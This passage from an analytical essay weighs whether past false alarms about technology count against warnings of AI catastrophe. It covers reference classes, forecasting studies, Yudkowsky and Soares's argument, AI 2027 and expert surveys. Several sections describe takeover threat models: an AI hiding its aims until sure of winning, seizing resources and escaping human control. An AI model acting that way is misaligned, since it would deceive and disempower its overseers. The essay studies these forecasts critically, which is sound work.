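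The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it first appears, because most such wars would leave many people alive to remember them. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* estimates the possible bias as the ratio of the present population to the population that a war would have left. In the worst case that Xia and colleagues studied, more than 5 billion people would die from hunger, leaving perhaps 3 billion out of 8 billion. Even someone who accepts the selection effect should therefore multiply the odds that a past war was likely by less than three. This limit would not apply to a war that killed everyone.

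One comment on *Nuclear war anthropics* argues that the long peace is weaker evidence about the risk of nuclear war for a family from Washington, D.C., which a war would probably have killed, than for a family in New Zealand, which would probably have survived. If Thomas is right, both families should draw the same conclusion, since they know the same history. The New Zealanders could have looked back on a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, and they too have seen 81 years without one.

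## Whether past false alarms count against warnings about AI

Skeptics about AI risk often argue that people have wrongly predicted for more than a century that some technology was about to destroy civilization, so the latest warnings are probably wrong too. How strong this argument is depends on how much more often people warn about real dangers than about harmless technologies, and nobody can work that out from a list of failed predictions alone.

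### A steady demand for stories of doom

Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium is the fullest statement of the case, and it both lists the failed predictions and explains them. He thinks modern societies have a strong appetite for stories in which technology destroys them. In his account, intellectuals begin by describing something that would be fatal if it went far enough, and they are usually right that it would be. Enough global warming, for example, would kill everyone. Some then describe how the disaster might arrive within a decade or two, which requires looser assumptions, and the careful ones say so. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, and nobody announces that the danger has passed.

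Landau-Taylor thinks the error is always to conclude that something will happen soon because it is possible in principle. Stories of machines turning on people go back at least to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, and Landau-Taylor thinks today's pessimists have mainly added the claim that such machines will soon exist.

If demand for stories about the end of civilization is constant, people will supply them whether or not anyone is building something dangerous, so one more story is weak evidence of danger. This is a better argument than a count of failed predictions because it gives a reason to expect the next warning to be as unreliable as the last.

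James Lewis argues similarly in the CSIS essay that fear of AI is the newest of many panics and that the earlier ones were all mistaken. Frightening stories attract larger audiences than happy ones, and Lewis thinks companies and commentators have learned to profit from this. He also blames the fear on a loss of confidence in democratic governments after the attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. He worries that exaggerated fear will produce regulations that slow economic growth and hurt poorer people most.

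Some of the history in both essays needs correcting. Landau-Taylor makes Attlee prime minister in 1932, thirteen years too early, though this does not affect the argument. More seriously, he treats *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on resources and pollution, as a failed prophecy. The book said the world would reach its limits within a hundred years if growth continued unchanged, so its deadline is 2072. He also credits industry with solving pollution, while noting that most wealthy countries passed laws requiring it to. Those laws followed years of warnings.

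Lewis counts a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people as a false alarm because Covid-19 killed 7 million, but that figure includes only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that nearly 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was much closer than he suggests. His list of catastrophes that never occurred includes the energy crisis, although the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, and the zombie apocalypse, which nobody forecast. He then exempts nuclear war as a real danger, but a list that leaves out justified alarms will contain only false ones.

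Other warnings were indeed false alarms. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Instead, world food production grew faster than the population.

Landau-Taylor is also right that something possible may not happen soon, but people sometimes have good reasons to think it will. In 1933 Szilard thought a nuclear chain reaction was possible. The discovery of fission later gave him good evidence that one was near, and in August 1939 he helped write a letter, which Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction was almost certain "in the immediate future" and might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The first chain reaction came in 1942.

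### How much a warning tells anyone

Suppose that 1,000 new technologies appear and that 20 of them, or 2 percent, could cause a catastrophe. People warn about 18 of those 20, or 90 percent. How strongly a warning indicates danger then depends on how many false alarms people raise about the 980 safe technologies.

| Share of safe technologies that attract warnings | Safe technologies with warnings | Dangerous technologies with warnings | Chance that a technology with a warning is dangerous |
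|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 18 | 65% |
| 5% | 49 | 18 | 27% |
| 30% | 294 | 18 | 6% |
| 90% | 882 | 18 | 2% |

At a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, 294 of the 312 warnings, or 94 percent, are false. Even with that record, a warning would be reason to roughly triple the estimated chance of danger, from 2 percent to about 6.

If people warn about 90 percent of both safe and dangerous technologies, a warning is worthless as evidence, and the chance of danger stays at 2 percent. A warning would lower that chance only if people warned more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones, and neither Landau-Taylor nor Lewis argues that they do. If alarmists warn about every technology, their warnings can be ignored. The danger of AI would still be whatever it seemed to be before anyone heard them, and estimating it would require looking at AI.

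Lists of false alarms also omit the number of safe technologies that attracted no warning, which is needed for the calculation. At 30 percent, that number is 686. Nobody predicted that refrigerators, ballpoint pens or shipping containers would end civilization. If every invention counts, false alarms are very rare and a warning is strong evidence of danger. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which technologies AI is compared with. Landau-Taylor could answer that only technologies important enough to frighten people should count, and that nearly all of those have attracted predictions of doom.

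A single example proves even less than a list. The blogger algon33 writes in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025) that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. The comparison shows only that people sometimes fear harmless things. People who worry about AI make the same mistake in reverse when they cite Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, which shows only that experts sometimes dismiss things that turn out to be possible.

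How someone chose the example also matters. A single case drawn at random from all past fears would be weak evidence about how often fears come true, and a failed prediction that someone went looking for is hardly evidence at all, because any long history contains a few.

False alarms can do harm even when they leave the danger unchanged. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of claims that human-level AI is near, fears a "boy-who-cried-wolf situation" when it does arrive (Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*). In the fable, the villagers had good reason to stop believing the boy, but they were wrong to conclude that there was no wolf.

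### Warnings that partly came true

algon33 disputes the failures themselves, arguing that many warnings people now laugh at were correct about what would happen. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Books did reduce people's ability to recite long poems from memory. Coffeehouses did help rebels to meet, and in July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café two days before the fall of the Bastille. What the warners got wrong, in algon33's view, was the scale of the harm and the size of the benefits. They said coffeehouses would destroy society when they had grounds to say only that coffeehouses would breed revolutionaries.

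The blogger titotal, who also wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, answered with warnings that had proved false. The biblical end of the world had not come on the date predicted a month earlier, Dungeons & Dragons had not turned its players into satanists, and the Y2K computer bug had not caused mass deaths. titotal thought that picking examples on either side was a very poor way to judge any particular warning. This is a fair criticism of algon33, who gives no evidence that the examples in algon33's own list are typical. Those examples also concern jobs, customs and politics, and none threatened most people's lives.

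Y2K is hard to classify as either a false alarm or a prevented disaster. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored each year as two digits, so the lack of trouble on 1 January 2000 may mean they succeeded. Skeptics reply that countries that did little also had few failures. But those countries may have had fewer old computers or used software that foreign companies had already repaired.

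The predictions about industrial war fit algon33's description better than coffee does. Bloch foresaw the trenches, and those who feared bombers in the 1930s foresaw burning cities. Their mistake was to conclude that these events would end civilization. If warnings about AI turned out the same way, AI would do great harm, but the world would recover. Few people who cite the failed prophecies as a reason for calm have that outcome in mind.

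### Predictions that nobody could record as correct

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. *Memetic Judo #1*, a collection of replies to common arguments against AI risk, therefore considers the lack of correct predictions weak evidence against AI risk. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* goes further and says, "For all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

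That goes too far if survival is evidence about risk, as Thomas argues. If humanity had been warned of ten independent dangers, each with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, its chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 1,000. If each danger had a 2 percent chance, its chance of surviving them all would have been 82 percent. Survival is therefore good evidence against forecasters who were nearly sure of extinction, but very weak evidence against those who thought it a small possibility.

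The problem also affects fewer predictions than it may seem to. Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilization, but if he had been right, plenty of people on other continents could have confirmed it. If the Air Staff's forecast of casualties had been right, most of Britain's population would still have been alive to confirm it.

### Which past cases resemble AI

The choice of reference class can change the answer enormously. One standard way to estimate a rate from very few cases is Laplace's rule of succession:

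chance that it happens next time = (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate above zero for something that has not happened yet. The table applies the rule to several possible classes. The 100 scares in the first row are an assumption, since no complete list exists. The five weapons are modern rifles and artillery, bombers, poison gas, the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb.

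| Reference class | Outcome | Cases | Times it happened | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technology scares | End of civilization | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| New weapons that people expected to end civilization | End of civilization | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| Technologies whose makers warned of human extinction | End of civilization | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| New weapons that people expected to end civilization | More than 50,000 deaths | 5 | 4 | 71% |

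None of these figures is a serious estimate of the danger from AI. The 33 percent comes almost entirely from the formula, because a single case is too few to outweigh the numbers the formula adds. But as the table shows, two people can agree on every historical fact and still arrive at 1 percent and 33 percent by choosing different classes. The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of class. No weapon on the list has ended civilization, but all except the hydrogen bomb have killed very large numbers of people.

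Skeptics usually prefer the broadest class of past fears, which has the advantage of many cases but mixes very different kinds of fear. Railways often appear on such lists, but Victorian doctors worried that the shaking and speed would drive passengers mad, not that trains would kill everyone.

It also mixes fears that specialists shared with fears that they rejected. In 2008 plaintiffs in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had examined the idea and found no danger. AI specialists disagree about the danger of AI, and *Memetic Judo #1* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the leading researchers who are worried. If almost every new technology frightens somebody, but only 5 percent of the safe ones frighten many of their leading specialists,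 then a warning from many leading specialists would raise the chance of danger in the earlier example to 27 percent.

In a passage of the same work, Will Petillo tries to count only the scares that a large share of the relevant experts supported. He finds four: population outgrowing the food supply, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. He considers the first false and the other three real dangers that people have averted or reduced. The ozone hole is a strong example of such a danger, because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible.

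Petillo says he made the list from memory. It omits the forecasts of the 1930s air-raid planners and of the psychiatrists who expected mass panic, though both groups were the experts of their day. Adding those two forecasts changes the count from three out of four to three out of six. Petillo also says that most such scares were about threats to human existence, which is doubtful for the ozone layer and for most forecasts of climate change.

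The third row of the table looks closest to AI, since some of the people who built the technology are among those warning about it. Such warnings may serve the speaker's interests, although many readers give them extra weight because they seem to do the opposite. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service exaggerated the power of poison gas to win support, and Lewis suspects some companies of using talk of an AI apocalypse in a similar way. That leaves nuclear weapons as the only clear precedent. Lewis thinks the nuclear danger was real, and decades of peace have not settled how large it was.

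### Forgotten and misquoted forecasts

People also remember past forecasts selectively. They often argue that AI's pioneers promised thinking machines within a few years, so nobody should believe such promises now. Muehlhauser (2016) traced the famous quotations to their sources and found that some of the optimism was real. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be improving themselves and transforming science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years.

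Other quotations are less reliable. In 1970 Life magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months by itself, although it could barely travel along a straight corridor.

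The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser thinks this makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting machines with general human-level ability. The context softens the forecast about jobs, but his prediction about what machines could do was still badly wrong.

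People quote the cautious forecasts much less often. In 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said the necessary work would take "five to 500 years". In 1972, in the earliest known survey of experts, 67 British and American computer scientists were asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human.

| Expected time | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
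| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The first group had been proved wrong by 1992, but it was the smallest of the three. Someone who knows only the famous quotations would think that nearly the whole field made the same mistake. Even the larger collections of old forecasts draw too heavily on a few groups. Muehlhauser examined one and found that about 70 percent of its entries came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

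Critics of particular forecasters face the same difficulty. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* discusses past predictions by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer to argue that AI will probably kill everyone. Its author at first thought of these as Yudkowsky's main predictions, then realized that the examples that came to mind first were probably a biased sample, and labeled them "cherry-picked."

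Reassuring forecasts that failed belong in the count too. Most military thinkers before 1914 expected a short war, and Groves expected the Soviet Union to take far longer than it did to build an atomic bomb. For decades tobacco companies told smokers that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful. A list of only false alarms, or only failed reassurances, will always make that kind of forecast look foolish. To compare warnings with reassurances, someone would have to collect both by a rule set before knowing how the forecasts turned out.

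### Studies of long-range forecasts

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of predictions of all kinds made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many predictions were too vague to score. A 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, for example, didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and without those nobody can measure calibration. There was also usually no simple forecasting method to compare the predictions with, which matters because a forecaster can build an impressive record by predicting things that everyone expects.

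A few old predictions were fairly accurate. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the level was about 370. Both extended steady trends, which is much easier than predicting a sudden disaster.

The best evidence comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 they asked 13 people which of 21 countries and groups would openly test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they asked 34 people similar questions, and also which countries' borders would change. Some participants specialized in the subject and others were well-informed generalists. The researchers waited until 2022 to score the longest forecasts.

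They mainly used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
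| Average Brier score, borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Nuclear forecasts above 50% that proved false | 15 of 66 | 37 of 83 |
| Nuclear forecasts below 50% where the country did test a bomb | 18 of 792 | 65 of 1,711 |

Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would cry wolf because it makes their subject look important. Everyone overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons on average, but the specialists did so less than the others, and more than three-quarters of their alarms proved right. The rates used in the invented example can also be calculated from the table, and they show that the specialists' warnings were very informative. Leaving out forecasts of exactly 50 percent, the specialists gave a high chance in 74 percent of their forecasts about countries that went on to test a bomb, and in only 2 percent of those about countries that did not.

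Specialists forecast border changes no better than non-specialists did, and on average both groups expected too few. The errors in both subjects grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

This evidence for expert warnings is encouraging but limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so thousands of judgments depend on three events. The researchers also chose questions that forecasters had a fair chance of answering correctly, about slow changes with known causes. The base rate depended on which countries they included. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions, or 12 percent. If the researchers had asked about all of the roughly 200 countries both times, the rate would have been about 1 percent, and most of the extra questions would have been very easy.

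In 1997 the same 34 people also judged the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the specialists' average was 11 percent and the others' was 18 percent. Nobody used one in that time, so the specialists scored better. For the hundred years after 1997, the two groups nearly agreed, with the specialists at 40 percent and the others at 42 percent.

Tetlock and colleagues then calculated how the scores would have changed if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, reversing the ranking. People who dismiss a rare catastrophe have the best record every year until it happens. For such dangers, the researchers recommend a logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily. If the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance gets a penalty of 4.6,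 twice the 2.3 for one who gave it 10 percent. Their Brier scores would differ only slightly, at 0.98 and 0.81.

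## Forecasts of AI catastrophe checked for the same errors

The number of failed predictions is weak evidence about AI. Knowing why they failed is more useful, because a reader can check an AI forecast for the same errors before its outcome is known. Seven questions cover most of these errors.

| Question | Where the error appeared |
|---|---|
| Did anyone measure the key number, or did the forecaster assume it? | Halsbury's tons of gas |
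| Was the sample typical? | The Air Staff's sixteen night raids |
| Did the forecaster multiply several worst cases? | The psychiatrists' millions of mental casualties |
| Did the forecast leave out how people would adapt? | Bloch's artillery tables |
| Did it leave out a possible outcome? | "One world or none" |
| Could it fail by a stated date? | Einstein's "inevitable" war |
| Does a reassuring limit rest on a known law, or only on the lack of a known method? | Haldane's doubts about atomic energy |

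The questions test how well a forecast's reasoning supports its conclusion, so a forecast with a bad answer can still be true. Wells predicted atomic bombs with no idea how one could work, and the United States later built one.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's deduction

*If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) starts from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a model until it scores well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and nobody can yet read its goals from those numbers. The model may therefore behave well in training but pursue something else afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favored ancestors who left many descendants yet produced people who use contraception.

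Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more materials and less interference, so an AI far more capable than people would have reason to take humanity's resources and prevent people from interfering. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to defeat humanity as easily as a chess program beats a human champion. They also think engineers would get only one attempt, because a failure would leave nobody able to correct it. They want governments to stop anyone from building such an AI, and their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers a draft treaty. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they regard loss of control as the "one easy call" about an otherwise hard-to-predict future.

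This reasoning resembles the 1946 case for world government: the conclusion follows if the premises hold, so most of the doubt concerns the premises. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A reader who thinks the pessimistic answer to each is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of disaster at 51 percent. To reach 99 percent, the reader would have to be 99.7 percent sure of each. A 51 percent chance of extinction would justify most of what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, but it would not support the certainty expressed in their title.

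Evolution is a single example, so it shows that a selection process can produce goals that differ from what it selects for, but not how often this happens or how large the difference will be. Engineers can also test a model and retrain it, whereas evolution involved no deliberate correction.

The claim about a single attempt matters most, because it would rule out adaptation. British officials overestimated air-raid deaths by a factor of fourteen, but they had time to build shelters and improve them between raids. If the first serious failure of an AI system left no second chance, nobody could learn in this way. The book's critics expect smaller failures to come first and frighten governments into acting. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a capable system would have reason to hide its aims until it was sure of winning, but neither side can settle the question by deduction.

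The forecast has no date and is conditional on somebody building the system, so years without a catastrophe would not refute the argument. "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", a reply by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu listed among the critiques in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, therefore has a point in its title. Researchers can, however, already use weaker models to test the premise about training.

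The last question in the table also applies to pessimists. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe. They may be right, but somebody may yet find a way, as others found a way to release atomic energy after Haldane saw none. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that companies should wait until somebody does.

### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of the following years. In it, an American company automates its programming, then its research, and each generation of AI helps build the next. By the end of 2027 the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. In one of the two endings, the AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers, as Irish Examiner's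 *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* recounts.

A story with this many steps is open to the same objection as Wells's novel, since each added step makes the whole less likely. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues made dated predictions and later graded them, which Wells never did. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. At that pace, an event set two years into the story would happen eight months late. By August their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. They counted public attention to AI as their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. The story also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026,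 which had probably not happened.

Kokotajlo and his coauthor Eli Lifland have changed their estimates of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental work a great deal. The table gives the dates by which they thought this had a 50 percent chance of happening, from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| When they made the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
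|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | 2035 |

Newspapers reported the last change as a postponed doomsday. The forecasters complained that they had never been confident of 2027, which they had considered the most likely single year, not the year by which the chance passed 50 percent. Their estimates have also moved earlier as well as later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Changing an estimate when evidence arrives is good practice, but estimates that move by years within months cannot be reliable to the year.

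The biggest change came in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with research caused most of the current speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that METR also found nothing that would stop progress from accelerating further.

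METR measured the key number, at least in part. Its investigators had internal test scores, staffing records and data on computing power, and they ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the speed-up. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method used to analyze the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up is a tentative judgment.

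The sample is one company, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. Some early AI researchers generalized too far from one task when, according to Muehlhauser, they thought that a program that mastered chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do little else. Current models do far more than play one game, so the comparison is only a reason not to treat a test score as a measure of overall ability.

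Outsiders also cannot check the work fully. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. British government departments in the 1930s repeated the figure of 50 casualties per ton without knowing its origin. An estimate based on secret evidence could spread in the same way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

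The AI Futures Project nevertheless revised its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4 percent in even their most aggressive model. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. They reached that date by several methods.

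| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among the four dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because every method relies heavily on the past year at one company. If that year was unusual, all four dates are wrong for the same reason.

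Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Better methods are only one source of progress, the other being more computing power for training, so doubling the total means discovering better methods roughly two to three times as fast. Discovery in turn needs both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the supply of experiments stays the same, then

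speed-up in labor = (speed-up in discovery)^(1/a)

where *a* is the weight of labor compared with experiments. Cotra gave the two equal weight, so *a* is one-half and the speed-up in discovery has to be squared, which gives a factor of four to nine. She raised this to about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic employees had informally reported about twelve.

The answer depends heavily on *a*, which nobody has measured well. Speeding up discovery by a factor of 2.5 requires speeding up labor by a factor of 3.7 if *a* is 0.7, 6.3 if it is 0.5, and 21 if it is 0.3. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and she calls the forecast that follows from it, superintelligence within a year, a naive extrapolation.

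*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how, in 1904, the American historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from the growth of coal production. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had no account of how coal would produce better thinking, whereas current forecasters can point to AI that does research. They still have to show that this research will keep producing better AI when experiments, chips or good ideas run short.

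Even a correct forecast of rapid AI progress does not show that catastrophe will follow, just as Bloch's figures on rifles could not show whether governments would fall. For a catastrophe to follow, the systems must also pursue harmful goals, escape control and defeat efforts to stop them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

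These forecasts have dates. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has slowed the work down, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about something it called likely. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has made a bolder forecast. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November he thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Because he described a possibility, a year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against his view.

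### Surveys of experts

Surveys avoid relying on one person's model, but small differences in wording produce very different answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the institute's 2026 survey, which asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports on a study whose definition of catastrophe included a million deaths. The table compares several answers.

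| Who answered | What they judged | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% |
| The same experts | AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% |
| Scientists, reported by International Business Times | Catastrophic harm within five years | 20% |
| Specialists worried about AI | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Skeptics, mostly superforecasters | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

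The first two figures appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The last two come from the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, for which 22 people who disagreed about the risk worked together to find out why. Their answers differ by a factor of more than 160, and wording cannot explain that gap because they answered the same question.

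People also change the claims as they repeat them. The headline in International Business Times says that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but the article's summary says that respondents gave catastrophe a 20 percent chance. These findings differ because a group's estimates can average 20 percent without anyone being sure. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 25 percent chance of human extinction, but he told an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Baldwin also went from a terrible outcome to a final one, within a single speech.

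Combining risks can also exaggerate them. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel considered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to weapons, and judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 85 percent. But they are not independent, because the pace of AI progress would affect most of them. The panelists rated the risks anonymously over several rounds and saw one another's reasons. This method reduces the influence of famous names, but it cannot make up for everyone's lack of experience with AI catastrophes.

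Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that over half the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work. This is a policy preference, not a forecast. Someone who accepts the low figure of 2 percent could share it, because a 2 percent chance of 800 million deaths means an expected 16 million deaths.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) also reports forecasts of when a majority of the institute's own panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert answered 2050, with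 a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 2047.

Those years apply only if it happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Without that condition, the chance by 2050 is about 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. The definition also requires AI to succeed in every such occupation, so AI could speed up its own development long before it meets the definition.

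The same survey also asked for a short-range forecast of a METR measure, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This suggests that the experts were too cautious about this measure, although one result is not enough to test their calibration.

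*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in forecasts to individual experts' uncertainty and half to disagreement between them, both of which a median conceals. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) objects to combining so many unknowns into a single "probability of doom". His example is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Such a number helps compare two people's views, but it rests on judgment, much as Bundy's and Kennedy's odds of war did in 1962.

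Forecasts from AI safety circles may also skew early, because people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join those circles. Lifland says he discounted the early dates he heard there in 2021 for this reason. He then moved his own estimate from 2060 to 2031 in four years, so the correction may have made his earlier forecasts worse.

### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known skeptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI methods advance faster than they are turned into products, and that people and organizations change how they work more slowly still. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too.

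They think this leaves time to adapt. Companies have commercial reasons to keep control of their systems, and regulators can demand it where mistakes are dangerous. They also favor many separate defenses over reliance on a perfectly behaved model. For example, a model that writes an email may be unable to tell whether a salesman or a fraudster asked for it, but the recipient's mail filter can still catch the fraud.

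Their argument accounts for adaptation, which the air-raid planners left out. History supports this, since Hamburg and Clydebank kept working after damage that the planners expected to end organized life. But the case for slow adoption rests on an observed pattern that may not hold for AI. Electric motors also could not help design better motors, as AI might. A technology might spread slowly through hospitals and banks while moving very fast inside the few companies that develop it, as METR's findings suggest.

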